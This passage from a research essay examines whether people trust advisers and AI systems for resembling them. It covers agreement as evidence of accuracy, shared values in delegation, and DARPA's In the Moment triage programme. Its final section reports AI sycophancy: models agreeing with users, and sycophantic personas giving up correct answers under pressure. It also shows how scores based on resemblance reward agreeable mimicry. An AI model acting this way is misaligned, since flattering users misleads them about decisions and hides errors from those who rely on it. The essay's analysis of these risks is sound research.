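| Grgić-Hlača: switching | 15 points | 18 points | 0.8 |
| Güngör: trust rating out of 7 | 2.0 | 0.9 (qualifications) | 2.1 |

These ratios depend heavily on the size of the differences the researchers created. In the shape-sorting experiments, political agreement differed by 60 percentage points and accuracy by 30. Dividing each effect by the size of its gap almost removes the advantage of resemblance. In the first run, each extra point of political agreement shifted consultations by 0.43 points, and each extra point of accuracy by 0.47. A point of agreement and a point of accuracy are not really the same unit, but the calculation shows that a ratio of 1.9 doesn't mean people care about politics twice as much as accuracy. The participants still chose poorly when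 they gave weight to political agreement, because it didn't help with the task.

Ratings don't consistently overstate the effect of resemblance compared with behaviour. In the shape-sorting experiments, resemblance mattered relatively more for ratings than for switching. With the decision aids, it mattered relatively less for ratings, though case difficulty may have inflated its effect on switching.

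Resemblance seems to matter less when people have better evidence about performance. It had the most weight when readers of a biography could judge only by qualifications, and when participants had to keep track of four advisers. It had less weight when people saw a single aid's performance marked 25 times. Shared values also counted for less than accuracy in Twyman and colleagues' experiment, where students could check both advisers against the true figures. This pattern is plausible and fits the effect of feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but the studies also differ in the kind of resemblance, the task and the participants.

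On this evidence, people trust advisers partly for resembling them and sometimes choose a similar adviser over a better one. They usually respond to performance too, and more strongly when they can observe it clearly. It is less certain how far this applies to AI systems that resemble their individual users, because Marks and colleagues matched advisers to each participant but presented them as people, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used machines that resembled people in general.

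## When it is reasonable to trust an adviser who agrees with you

The people who considered an adviser's politics when choosing whom to consult about sorting shapes made a mistake, because politics had nothing to do with the task. But resemblance is sometimes relevant. A birdwatcher who recognises the common species can reasonably trust a guide about the rare ones if the guide names the common ones correctly. Parents choosing a guardian for their children have good reason to look for someone with similar values.

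These examples rest on different arguments. The birdwatcher treats agreement as evidence that the guide is accurate. The parents want someone who will decide as they would have wished, because they won't be there to object. Both arguments are sound under certain conditions, but they justify trust based on different kinds of resemblance.

### Agreement as evidence of accuracy

Suppose a trustor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. Their adviser is right either 85% or 55% of the time, and they think the two are equally likely. They never learn the correct answers. Can they work out which kind of adviser they have?

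People can use agreement to judge an adviser if the adviser's mistakes are independent of their own, which means that the adviser is as likely to be wrong on the questions they get wrong as on the ones they get right. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, and the adviser is right either 85% or 55% of the time. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.64 with the better adviser and 0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.52 with the worse one. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the adviser is the better one by 0.64/0.52, or about 1.23, and each disagreement by 0.36/0.48, or 0.75.

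A single agreement is weak evidence that an adviser is accurate, but the evidence accumulates over many questions. If the adviser agrees with the trustor on 18 of 20 questions, the trustor should be about 96% sure that the adviser is right 85% of the time. If the adviser agrees on 13, the trustor should be only about 66% sure.

This works only for a trustor who beats chance. If the trustor is right with probability *t* and the adviser with probability *p*, then

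probability of agreement = (1 − *t*) + (2*t* − 1) × *p*

When *t* is one half, the second term is zero and agreement is equally likely with any adviser. The people sorting shapes were in this position, so they could have learned nothing even from an adviser's agreement about the shapes. A trustor who does worse than chance should take agreement as a bad sign. Experts can learn quickly from agreement. Someone who is right 95% of the time will agree with the better adviser on about 82% of questions and with the worse one on about 55%.

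Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, because independent people rarely make the same mistake. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, each agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.4 instead of 1.23.

Disagreement is also stronger evidence against an adviser when the trustor felt sure of the answer, as a birdwatcher might when identifying a robin. If the trustor is right 90% of the time when they feel sure and 55% of the time when they don't, a disagreement on a question they felt sure about roughly halves the odds that the adviser is the better one, while a disagreement on one they felt unsure about lowers the odds by only 6%.

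### When mistakes are shared

In the earlier invented example, adviser A agrees with the trustor on 90% of questions, or 18 in 20, and adviser B agrees on 64%, or about 13 in 20. By the reasoning above, the trustor would be 96% sure that A is right 85% of the time, but only 66% sure that B is. In fact, B is right 85% of the time, and A is right 70% of the time, no more often than the trustor.

The inference fails because adviser A shares most of the trustor's mistakes, but the trustor could have noticed that A agreed too often. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a perfect adviser on only 70% of yes-or-no questions. An independent adviser who is right 85% of the time would agree with that person on 18 or more of 20 questions only about 1% of the time.

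The trustor was wrong to consider only two possibilities. Suppose they had also allowed a 10% chance that the adviser was like A, and split the remaining 90% equally between the other two possibilities. After 18 agreements, they would be about 88% sure that the adviser shared their mistakes and only 11% sure that the adviser was right 85% of the time. After 13 agreements, they would still be about 66% sure they had the better adviser, so they would now prefer B.

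A fallible person should therefore find very high agreement suspicious, but they can only do so if they know how fallible they are. Someone who wrongly believes they are right 95% of the time would see nothing odd in 18 agreements. If they really were that accurate, a good independent adviser would have about a one in four chance of agreeing with them that often.

Shared mistakes also affect how much an adviser's agreement should reassure the trustor about a particular answer. The trustor's answer is right 93% of the time when B agrees with it but only 72% of the time when A does, which is barely more often than the trustor is right overall.

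*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how people can count the same evidence twice when they combine an AI's opinion with their own. In the model, a worker and an AI each have a set of clues, and some clues are shared. If the two are equally well informed and the worker already has half of the AI's clues, each opinion should get two thirds of the weight it would deserve if the opinions were independent. A worker who ignores the overlap gives both opinions full weight.

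In that case the worker chooses the right answer as often as before, but is too confident in it. If the AI is less well informed than the worker, double counting can also lead to worse choices. For example, if the AI has half of the worker's clues and no others, then by the model's formula a worker who is right 70% of the time alone would be right about 69% of the time after consulting it. This loss is so small that false confidence is probably the greater danger. A doctor might, for instance, cancel a second test because a program agrees with the diagnosis.

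It is less clear how often people make this mistake. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older AI models. The data had too little overlap to show whether people ignored the overlap. It was clearer that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, though its help still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points.

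### How small biases distort trust

A common case between independent mistakes and copied ones is that a person's reasoning leans slightly towards their politics. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who follow the news on many subjects but never learn the truth. These people judge each source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they assume to be unbiased.

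Accuracy in the model is a correlation with the truth. Bias is a correlation with the conservative position, so a liberal bias is negative. If people don't know where each party stands on an issue but do know how accurate their own reasoning is, their trust in a source eventually settles at

trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy

A person whose own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1 would give a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 exactly the trust it deserves, 0.6. Their trust in a like-minded source with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 would be 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.7)/0.2, or 0.65. They would trust it more than the neutral source, which is twice as accurate. If that source had the opposite bias, their trust in it would be −0.05, so they would think it slightly worse than useless.

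A small bias has such a large effect because the person knows little. Even a perfect source would correlate at only 0.2 with their reasoning, so they take any noticeable match as a sign of high accuracy. If their own accuracy were 0.5, their trust in the like-minded source would be 0.44, and they would prefer the neutral one. The people who know least about a subject, and so most need an adviser, are therefore the most easily misled.

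Everyone in this model reasons correctly from one false assumption, that their own thinking is unbiased. They can't give it up, because people who trusted nothing to begin with could never learn which sources to trust, as Gentzkow and colleagues show. People who see every source can still disagree as much as those who see only one, because they judge every source by their own biased thinking. They need a way to check the facts that doesn't depend on their own opinions.

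### Judging advisers without feedback

People use agreement to judge machines when they have no better evidence. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. Each person had help from one of three models. Lu and Yin chose the first 20 cases because people tend to feel sure about them. One model gave the popular answer in all 20 cases, another in 14 and the third in 8. Each model was right in 14 cases, and nobody received feedback.

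The models then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. When a model disagreed with them, people switched to its answer more often if it had agreed with them earlier. The difference between the most and least agreeable models was about half a standard deviation. People also thought the agreeable model was more accurate and competent.

Agreement was a particularly bad guide here because most people chose the wrong answer in six of the first 20 cases. The model that always gave the popular answer made the same six mistakes. The model that agreed with people least got those six cases right, and made its six mistakes on cases that most people could judge correctly without help. People relied on this model least, even though it could have helped them most.

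In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. Among those whose model had been 80% accurate, reliance was even slightly higher if it had often disagreed with them, though this could be due to chance. This would be sensible, because someone whose model contradicts them half the time and is still usually right should doubt their own judgement.

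A third experiment tested whether people's confidence in their own answers matters, as the arithmetic suggests it should. Disagreeing with the model reduced people's reliance on it more when they had felt sure of their own answers, but only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. This result is less certain because the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

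In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) varied advisers' agreement and accuracy separately. Without feedback, people's trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, not on how often the adviser was right, even when they were asked to rate the adviser's accuracy. Yet both agreement and accuracy affected how much the advice changed people's confidence in their answers, so people seem to have picked up some information about accuracy that they didn't use in their ratings.

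A conversation with a chatbot may give people little information about whether the chatbot is right. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the assistant was either always right or always wrong, and in both cases it agreed with each student in two of the first four conversations. The assistant that was always right supported two correct answers and challenged two mistakes, while the one that was always wrong supported two mistakes and challenged two correct answers. The researchers had picked questions on which each student felt very sure, so students' confidence could not help them tell whether the assistant was right. Students who received no feedback could judge the assistant only by the quality of its arguments, and they found the two assistants about equally persuasive.

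Psychologists often call it confirmation bias when people trust advice because it matches their own view. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that mental health professionals and psychology students were more inclined to trust and accept a mock AI system's recommendations when these matched their initial diagnoses. Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the system disagreed with them.

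A well-calibrated expert would also trust a system more when it agrees with them. If a psychologist is usually right, a system that contradicts them is probably wrong more often than one that agrees, and the more accurate the psychologist, the stronger the evidence that agreement provides. To show bias, a study would have to measure people's accuracy, rather than rely on their claims to expertise, and find that they respond to agreement more strongly than that accuracy justifies.

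There is better evidence that people give too little weight to disagreement. In the data behind *Beyond AI advice*, people accepted only 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them.

A second adviser can make this worse. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that saw answers from two AIs. The teams generally used this help well, but when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to take the correct advice 64.5% of the time. Keeping its answer can be reasonable, because if two equally good AIs contradict each other, their opinions cancel out and the team is left with its own judgement. However, a quiz question usually has many possible wrong answers, so a team and an AI that give the same one probably share a misconception. If they do, the AI's agreement is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

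### Shared values when someone else decides

When the adviser makes the decision, other things matter besides accuracy. Suppose a hospital manager lets a deputy decide how many nurses work each night. The best number, given the manager's priorities, depends on how many patients will arrive. Suppose also that the harm from a wrong number grows with the square of the error, so being off by four nurses is four times as bad as being off by two.

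A deputy can get the number wrong in two ways. They may consistently want more nurses than the manager does because they care more about safety and less about cost. This constant difference is the deputy's bias. They may also misjudge the number of patients, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. If these errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the bias, then

expected loss = bias² + variance of the errors

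One deputy shares the manager's priorities exactly but forecasts poorly, with a bias of 0 and an error variance of 9, so the expected loss is 9. Another always wants two nurses too many but forecasts well, with an error variance of 1, so the expected loss is 2² + 1 = 5. The manager should choose the deputy with different priorities unless that deputy's bias is greater than about 2.8 nurses.

In political science, the "ally principle" is the idea that politicians should delegate to people whose preferences are close to their own. The formula shows that this is good advice when candidates are equally well informed, because choosing the one with the most similar preferences then minimizes expected loss. But a well-informed outsider can be a better choice than a less informed ally.

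Shared values matter less if the deputy only gives advice. A manager who knows that the deputy always asks for two nurses too many can subtract two, which reduces the expected loss from 5 to 1. This doesn't work if the manager doesn't know whether the deputy asks for too many nurses or too few. It may also stop working if the deputy finds out and starts asking for four too many.

The size and direction of an AI system's bias are often unknown. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) criticise classic economic models of delegation for assuming that the person delegating knows the agent's bias. They instead treat the bias as uncertain and weigh it against the agent's accuracy and its reach, meaning the options and situations it has access to.

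In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she opens it if she decides for herself. She could instead let Bob decide. Bob learns one amount that isn't in the box before he chooses, but opening it is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, and she doesn't know which. If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, his extra knowledge would raise her average winnings to 2.33. Because his interests differ from hers, she would average only 1.92, slightly less than she gets on her own, so she should decide for herself.

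In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs and differ only in reach, because Bob can open two valuable boxes that Alice can't. If she chose sensibly, Alice would win 0.67 per box on average, while Bob would win 1.90 for her. Even if he kept 1 from each box as a fee, she would do better by delegating. Reach can also make delegation worse. For example, an AI system might get into high-stakes automated negotiations that its user would never have entered.

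Herrmann and colleagues also ask when someone should be willing to let an agent make every decision for them. They prove that this requires almost perfect alignment. Once the person knows what the agent believes and wants, they must agree with its preferences over every pair of options. Roughly, this is because any difference in values will matter to some decision, and someone who delegates everything has delegated that decision too. Delegating a particular type of decision requires much less agreement, so people can sensibly let an accountant with different politics do their taxes.

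The proof assumes that people and AI systems consistently maximise expected utility, which they rarely do. It still gives a good reason to require closer agreement on values as a system takes on a wider range of decisions.

A system can share most of its users' priorities without being personalised. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who can act on what they already know, gather more information, or delegate to a generative AI system. If the system doesn't lean in any overall direction from the average person, people with more unusual preferences have less reason to delegate to it. Suppose a staffing system has average priorities and an error variance of 1, and managers who decide alone have an expected loss of 5. Any manager whose ideal number of nurses is within two of the average should use the system. Only managers with more unusual priorities need one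 that resembles them personally. This may be why personalisation made no difference to trust in Bhat and Shi's first experiment.

### Which kinds of resemblance matter

The argument from accuracy supports trusting an adviser who makes the same decisions as you, or holds the same factual opinions, on questions that have right answers. Those questions should be similar to the ones you need help with, and the adviser must have answered them without knowing what you thought. A chatbot that has already read your opinion could agree with it whether or not it was true. Shared errors produce just as much agreement as shared right answers, but this argument gives you no reason to trust an adviser for making the same errors as you.

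The argument from delegation supports choosing an adviser who shares your values, but only the values that affect the decision. The hospital manager needs a deputy with similar views about safety and cost, but it doesn't matter whether they like the same music. Someone choosing a person to distribute a charity's money might reasonably consider that person's politics as well.

When competent experts disagree, an adviser's agreement with you can be evidence of shared values rather than accuracy. Suppose a triage system always puts first the patient a doctor would treat first. The match may come from shared priorities, or from a shared mistake about how long a certain wound can wait. The doctor can find out by checking the system's estimates of how long patients can safely wait against the records of past patients.

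Neither argument gives people much reason to trust an adviser because the adviser resembles them in manner or personality. A familiar way of talking may make advice easier to follow, but it is no evidence that the advice is good.

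## Scoring an AI by its match to one person's decisions

In the Moment, a DARPA research programme that began in 2022, mostly concerns military triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone at once. Its researchers score an AI system by how closely its choices match those of a particular person, and test whether a higher score makes that person trust it more. They face, on a large scale, the problem of telling whether a match reflects shared priorities or shared mistakes.

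DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the call for proposals that launched the programme, starts from the problem that nobody can calculate an error rate for decisions that have no right answer. DARPA therefore wanted to base trust on how far a system shares important human attributes. It adopted Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust but focused on one form, the willingness to let an algorithm make difficult decisions without a human checking them.

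The call gives two examples of how the military might use such a system. Small units with little medical training could carry one modelled on a group of highly experienced triage experts. A field hospital could have one tuned to its commander, perhaps a senior trauma surgeon, who would probably be held responsible for the system's decisions. The second example is a strong case for matching an individual, because someone who has to answer for decisions has a good claim to set the priorities behind them.

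### Attributes and profiles

A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in how someone decides. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present the programme's main results for four of them:

- Merit focus is how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone prioritises patients by their connection to the decision-maker's own military unit.
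- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far someone prioritises looking for more casualties over treating the ones they have.

Researchers measure these tendencies with probes, which are mostly multiple-choice questions about invented emergencies. Each probe requires a choice that should reveal a particular attribute. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to turn the answers into a profile. The study looked at two other attributes, how much priority a person gives to saving as many lives as possible and how much they give to patients' later quality of life. In one probe, the person sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action.

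Each answer has a value on the attribute, and a statistical method called kernel density estimation smooths a person's values into a curve. The curve shows how often the person's answers fall at different levels of the attribute. An average would not show this, because a medic who always chooses moderate answers can have the same average as one who alternates between extremes.

Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per scenario. They used about 12 per attribute in one study and cut this to six per scenario in the next, so their profiles were rough. But there is some evidence that profiles like these reflect how people behave. McVay and colleagues report that people's answers to the probes predicted what they did in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated patients and their decisions about evacuation.

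### Steering a language model

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) showed how to make a language model decide like someone with a given attribute. The study used 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, which is close to merit focus. The scenarios' writers labelled the choices as high or low on the relevant attribute.

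The simplest way to steer the model was a prompt that defined the attribute and described how it shows in someone's decisions. Hu and colleagues then added a form of voting. To steer a model towards high fairness, they ran it five times with a high-fairness prompt and five times with a low-fairness one. They counted each choice from the first set as a vote for that option and each choice from the second as a vote against it. Suppose the model chose patient A four times and patient B once with the high-fairness prompt, then A once and B four times with the low-fairness prompt. Patient A would score 4 − 1 = 3 and patient B would score 1 − 4 = −3, so the system would treat A first.

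The best of the four models, a version of Meta's Llama 2, made the intended choice about half the time without steering. The prompt raised this to 80% for high targets and 76% for low ones, and voting raised it further to 83% and 86%. The method failed with another model, Falcon, which made the intended choice slightly less than half the time for both high and low targets, even after voting. These models are now very old, but McVay and colleagues report that steering also worked with later ones. Their steered systems matched the target significantly better than unsteered ones on all four attributes, and also when the target was a real participant's profile across all four.

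*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of steering changing a model's decision. A thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt. The unsteered model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are more serious. When steered towards high moral desert, it treats the other person first, on the grounds that they have more "moral merit".

Hu's team later developed a method that handles several attributes at once. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on moral questions from an internet forum and on ratings of chatbot answers. The model scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, and a fixed rule picks the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. Suppose a medic's profile is 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. An option that scores 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.14 away from this profile, and one that scores 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.72 away,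 so the rule picks the first.

This rule would be risky in triage, because an injury's severity would matter only if it affected the attribute scores. DARPA's call asked for algorithms that balance the facts of the situation against a preference for certain attributes.

### Three ways to compute the score

DARPA wanted an alignment score that would typically run from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment), and asked applicants how they would design it to correlate with human trust. It left the formula to them, and researchers have used several.

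*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest score. A decision-maker scores 1 if it makes the same choice as the participant and 0 if it makes the opposite one.

Hu and colleagues calculate the share of choices that have the intended label for each attribute, and then average across attributes:

alignment accuracy = average over attributes of (choices that match the target / all choices)

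The target is either "high" or "low", so this formula measures how well researchers can steer a system, not how closely it resembles a real person.

Cohn and colleagues compare the person's curve with the AI's, using a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the person's distribution, Q is the AI's and M is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

where D(P, M) is the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*m*) over all possible answers, and *p* and *m* are the probabilities of an answer under P and M. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all, so a lower divergence means closer alignment. To take a simplified case with two possible answers, suppose a medic chooses to save the most lives on 80% of probes. An AI that does so on 60% of probes has a divergence of 0.03 from the medic, and one that does so on 20% has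 a divergence of 0.28.

Matching someone's profile is different from matching their decisions. A medic and an AI could each choose to save the most lives in half of all cases, and so have identical profiles, but never make that choice in the same case. Smith and colleagues' score has the opposite weakness, because the same choice made for a different reason counts as a full match. One of the chatbots in Park and colleagues' study recommended the option that fit the user's values but argued for it from other values, and it would have scored 1.

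### Does a higher score mean more trust?

At the programme's launch, DARPA planned to show triage professionals the decisions of an aligned algorithm, an unaligned one and a human, without revealing which was which. The professionals would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Hiding who made each decision is a good way to stop people's general feelings about AI from affecting the results.

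Cohn and colleagues first ran a trial with 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors and nurses, and found no significant link between alignment and trust for either attribute. They then changed the scenarios, partly by adding estimates of how badly each patient was hurt, and ran another study. In that study, alignment predicted trust and willingness to delegate for the attribute about saving lives, but not for the one about quality of life. Finally, they re-estimated the profiles from that study by comparing people's answers with those of a larger group. With the new profiles, alignment predicted trust for both attributes.

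The changes may well have improved a crude measure. But if researchers revise a score because it doesn't predict trust, they are more likely to get one that does, partly by chance. The re-estimated result would be more convincing if it held up with new participants.

Smith and colleagues tested 263 people with no medical training, recruited online. Participants made decisions in four triage scenarios, then saw what a synthetic decision-maker had done in similar ones. For example, two paired scenarios might both involve an injured child, but with different injuries. When the decision-maker's choice matched the participant's, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. If half of the participants would have rated a mismatched decision-maker above a certain level, about 65% would have rated a matched one above it.

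This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trust survey included statements about whether the decision-maker shared the participant's approach. Participants who noticed the decision-maker had made the same choice they did would naturally agree with those statements, whether or not they trusted it more. Even so, the correlation between matching and trust was only 0.15 among the 218 participants from Reddit and 0.22 among the 45 from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

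The same study varied whether participants saw an explanation of each choice, could open one with a button, or got none. Smith and colleagues write in the abstract that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI, but their regression doesn't support this. Neither interaction between matching and explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.89 and p = 0.36), and the estimates were in the opposite direction. Compared with no explanation, displaying one multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by about 1.5 when the choices differed and by about 1.1 when they matched.

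The most relevant results come from McVay and colleagues, who tested 64 military medical personnel. Most of the people they recruited were combat medics. After each participant answered the probes, the researchers selected the target profiles most and least like that participant's. The participant then saw decisions by an AI steered to each profile and by an unsteered baseline, and rated their trust in each decision-maker.

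Alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 when the AI was steered on one attribute and at 0.23 when it was steered on several. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

DARPA's call had set preliminary goals for both kinds of measure. The aligned AI reached the goal for delegation in the programme's second phase, which was 85% in one part of the call and 80% in another. The correlations fell well short of the other goal, an intraclass correlation of 0.5 between the score and trust. An intraclass correlation is a slightly different statistic, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

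*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (published online in October 2025) reports two studies that also support the programme's hypothesis. In the first, alignment predicted trust for six attributes in a mass casualty scenario. The second was more medically realistic and included two types of AI. In that study, alignment predicted both trust and willingness to use the AI.

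It is unclear whether this would hold outside medicine. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, the software company where Hu works, describes a second phase that began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. Experts in that field also face conflicting priorities, such as keeping data confidential and keeping a system available to users. But McVay and colleagues mention cyber defence only as a possible direction for future research, and all their results are medical.

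### A strong preference and a weak correlation

A correlation of 0.23 means that alignment statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. It can be this low alongside an 85% preference for the aligned AI because people use rating scales differently. Suppose one medic gives the aligned AI a 5 and the baseline a 4, and another gives them a 2 and a 1. Both medics prefer the aligned AI, but alignment explains only 10% of the variation in the four ratings. Most of the variation comes from the first medic giving higher ratings overall, which doesn't affect a direct choice between the two AIs.

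The 85% therefore better predicts which of two systems people will pick, at least when they have little other information. The medics compared decisions in invented emergencies, and neither system had a record of patients saved or lost. In the experiments that varied resemblance and performance separately, resemblance seemed to matter less when people had clear evidence of performance. A medic might still choose the baseline if it had a better record.

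The choice of target profiles probably made the correlation larger than it would be in practice. The researchers showed people the systems most and least like them, so alignment varied widely. This makes an effect easier to detect, but real systems may differ much less. If their alignment varied half as much, a correlation of 0.23 would fall to about 0.12. Hiring research has the reverse problem, called range restriction, in which a narrow range of candidates makes the correlation smaller.

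Imprecise profiles, by contrast, lower the measured correlation. If only half of the variation in alignment scores reflected real differences between people and systems, the correlation with accurately measured alignment would be about 0.33, which would still account for only 11% of the variation in trust. Some profiles may also have led to choices that looked better to nearly everyone, which could raise the correlation even if resemblance had no effect on trust.

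### What the score leaves out

None of these trust studies measured the quality of the AI's decisions against a standard independent of the participants. This follows from the programme's premise, but even difficult decisions depend partly on medical facts. If a medic and an AI both underestimate the danger of a certain wound, they will tend to make the same choices, which will raise a score based on matching decisions.

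Turek (2024) writes in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the AI community often bases trust on technical performance, such as error rates, while the programme focuses on human attributes, such as expertise, risk tolerance and rule following. Including expertise would bring the score closer to decision quality, but the four attributes in McVay and colleagues' study all concern priorities. In Herrmann and colleagues' terms, the score measures an agent's values but not its accuracy or reach.

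Scoring an AI this way also raises the question of which priorities it should copy. Hu and colleagues define fairness as treating people alike regardless of their group membership, and give favouring one's own group as an example of unfairness. By that definition, a medic with a high affiliation focus is unfair. Yet a system steered to match this medic would get a high alignment score for putting soldiers from the medic's unit first, and the medic might trust it more as a result.

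The argument for delegating to someone with similar values works best when the person delegating has the right to set the priorities, as a hospital manager may when balancing staffing costs against safety. It is weaker when a medic is deciding whom to treat first. The medic has some discretion, but the patients have the most at stake, and a wounded soldier from another unit has no reason to want an AI that copies the medic's loyalties.

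DARPA's original plan offered some protection against this. The systems would copy experts whom others already trusted to make critical decisions, and any individual they were matched to would be one of those experts or resemble them. Commanders could then exclude anyone whose skill or priorities they thought unacceptable. In McVay and colleagues' study, by contrast, the AI's match was measured against the profile of the person rating it.

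The programme's researchers could reply that alignment is meant to add to competence, not replace it. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence". Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* says that systems should make accurate recommendations and also reflect human values, because accuracy isn't enough when a decision involves ethical trade-offs.

This position is reasonable, because if two options are both medically sound, a hospital commander has good reason to want a system that picks the one they would have picked. But the position implies that evaluators should first check that a system recommends only options that competent medics could defend, and use the alignment score only for systems that pass. The trust studies tested the second step without reporting an independent check of the first. They also can't show whether medics would notice if a closely aligned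 system was medically worse.

The choice of attributes raises a similar problem, because an attribute can predict trust without improving decisions, as affiliation focus might. DARPA wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that it still needed "to understand what to align to" and was looking for attributes that predict trust. Holbrook and Wagner (2025) argue in *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* that people already tend to trust AI too much, including in grave decisions, and that human-aligned AI will often need to counter this tendency. If they are right, an AI that a medic trusts because it shares the medic's priorities may sometimes need to reduce that trust.

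## Whether scores based on resemblance reward agreeable mimicry

Once developers use an alignment score to choose or train AI systems, they have a reason to make systems that match people's decisions, whether or not those decisions are good. Ratings from users create a similar incentive, because people tend to trust a chatbot more when it shares their opinions. The argument against both kinds of score goes like this:

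1. A system scores higher if it resembles the person it is meant to satisfy.
2. It can resemble that person more closely without making better decisions.
3. Resemblance is cheaper to produce than better decisions.
4. Developers who select or train systems on the score will therefore get agreeable mimicry, which is resemblance that wins approval without improving decisions or serving the trustor's real aims.

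Whether the premises are true depends on what the system copies and how the score is calculated.

### What a system can copy

A chatbot can copy a user's manner without changing its advice, for instance by answering short, blunt messages in short, blunt sentences.

A chatbot can also echo the user's opinions. Suppose someone says their plan for a café is sound, and the chatbot agrees. The person wants the café to stay open, so a chatbot that served their aims would tell them if the rent was too high. Most research on mimicry concerns this kind of failure. It is part of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear.

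A system that reproduces someone's decisions can be hard to distinguish from one that serves that person's goals. Suppose a doctor wants to save as many lives as possible but underestimates the danger of a certain abdominal wound, and so chooses the wrong patient by their own priorities in 10 of 100 cases. A system that copies the doctor will match all 100 decisions, while one that shares the doctor's priorities and knows the facts about the wound will match only 90. The copy gets the higher alignment score, although the doctor would surely prefer the other system if they knew about the mistake.

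### Choosing the best of ten systems

Suppose a developer has ten systems and keeps the one with the highest score, where

score = 2 × resemblance + 1 × quality

Resemblance and quality are both measured in standard deviations from the average and are initially independent. The weights are invented.

The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in resemblance is 2/√5 times this, or 1.38 standard deviations, and the expected gain in quality is 1/√5 times this, or 0.69. If the developer had chosen on quality alone, the expected gain in quality would have been 1.54.

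Choosing by the score helps the developer find a better system, but achieves less than half of the possible improvement. The chosen system is also worse than average about 23% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if the developer chooses on quality.

The result changes if resemblance and quality are correlated. If the correlation is *r*, then

gain in quality = 1.54 × (1 + 2*r*) / √(5 + 4*r*)

| Correlation between resemblance and quality | Gain in resemblance | Gain in quality |
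|---:|---:|---:|
| +0.5 | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| 0 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 1.33 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 1.38 | −0.69 |

If the correlation is below −0.5, the developer would do better to pick a system at random.

Even without a negative correlation, the expected gain in quality can shrink when resemblance is easy to adjust, because developers will probably produce systems that differ a lot in resemblance and only a little in quality. If the ten systems vary three times as much in resemblance as before, the expected gain falls from 0.69 to 0.25, because differences in resemblance almost entirely determine which system scores highest.

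The correlation can also depend on the questions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Three had written instructions to adopt a persona, which was either "objective" (judging claims on their merits), mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no such instructions. All four were right on 53% to 54% of a set of difficult exam questions. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer on another set, the objective persona ended up right 82% of the time, the model without instructions 60%, the mildly sycophantic persona 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

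Agreeableness therefore barely reduced the quality of answers when the user had expressed no opinion, but reduced it greatly when the user was pushing a wrong one. A developer who tested these personas only on exam questions would conclude that resemblance and quality were unrelated.

### What people reward when they rate answers

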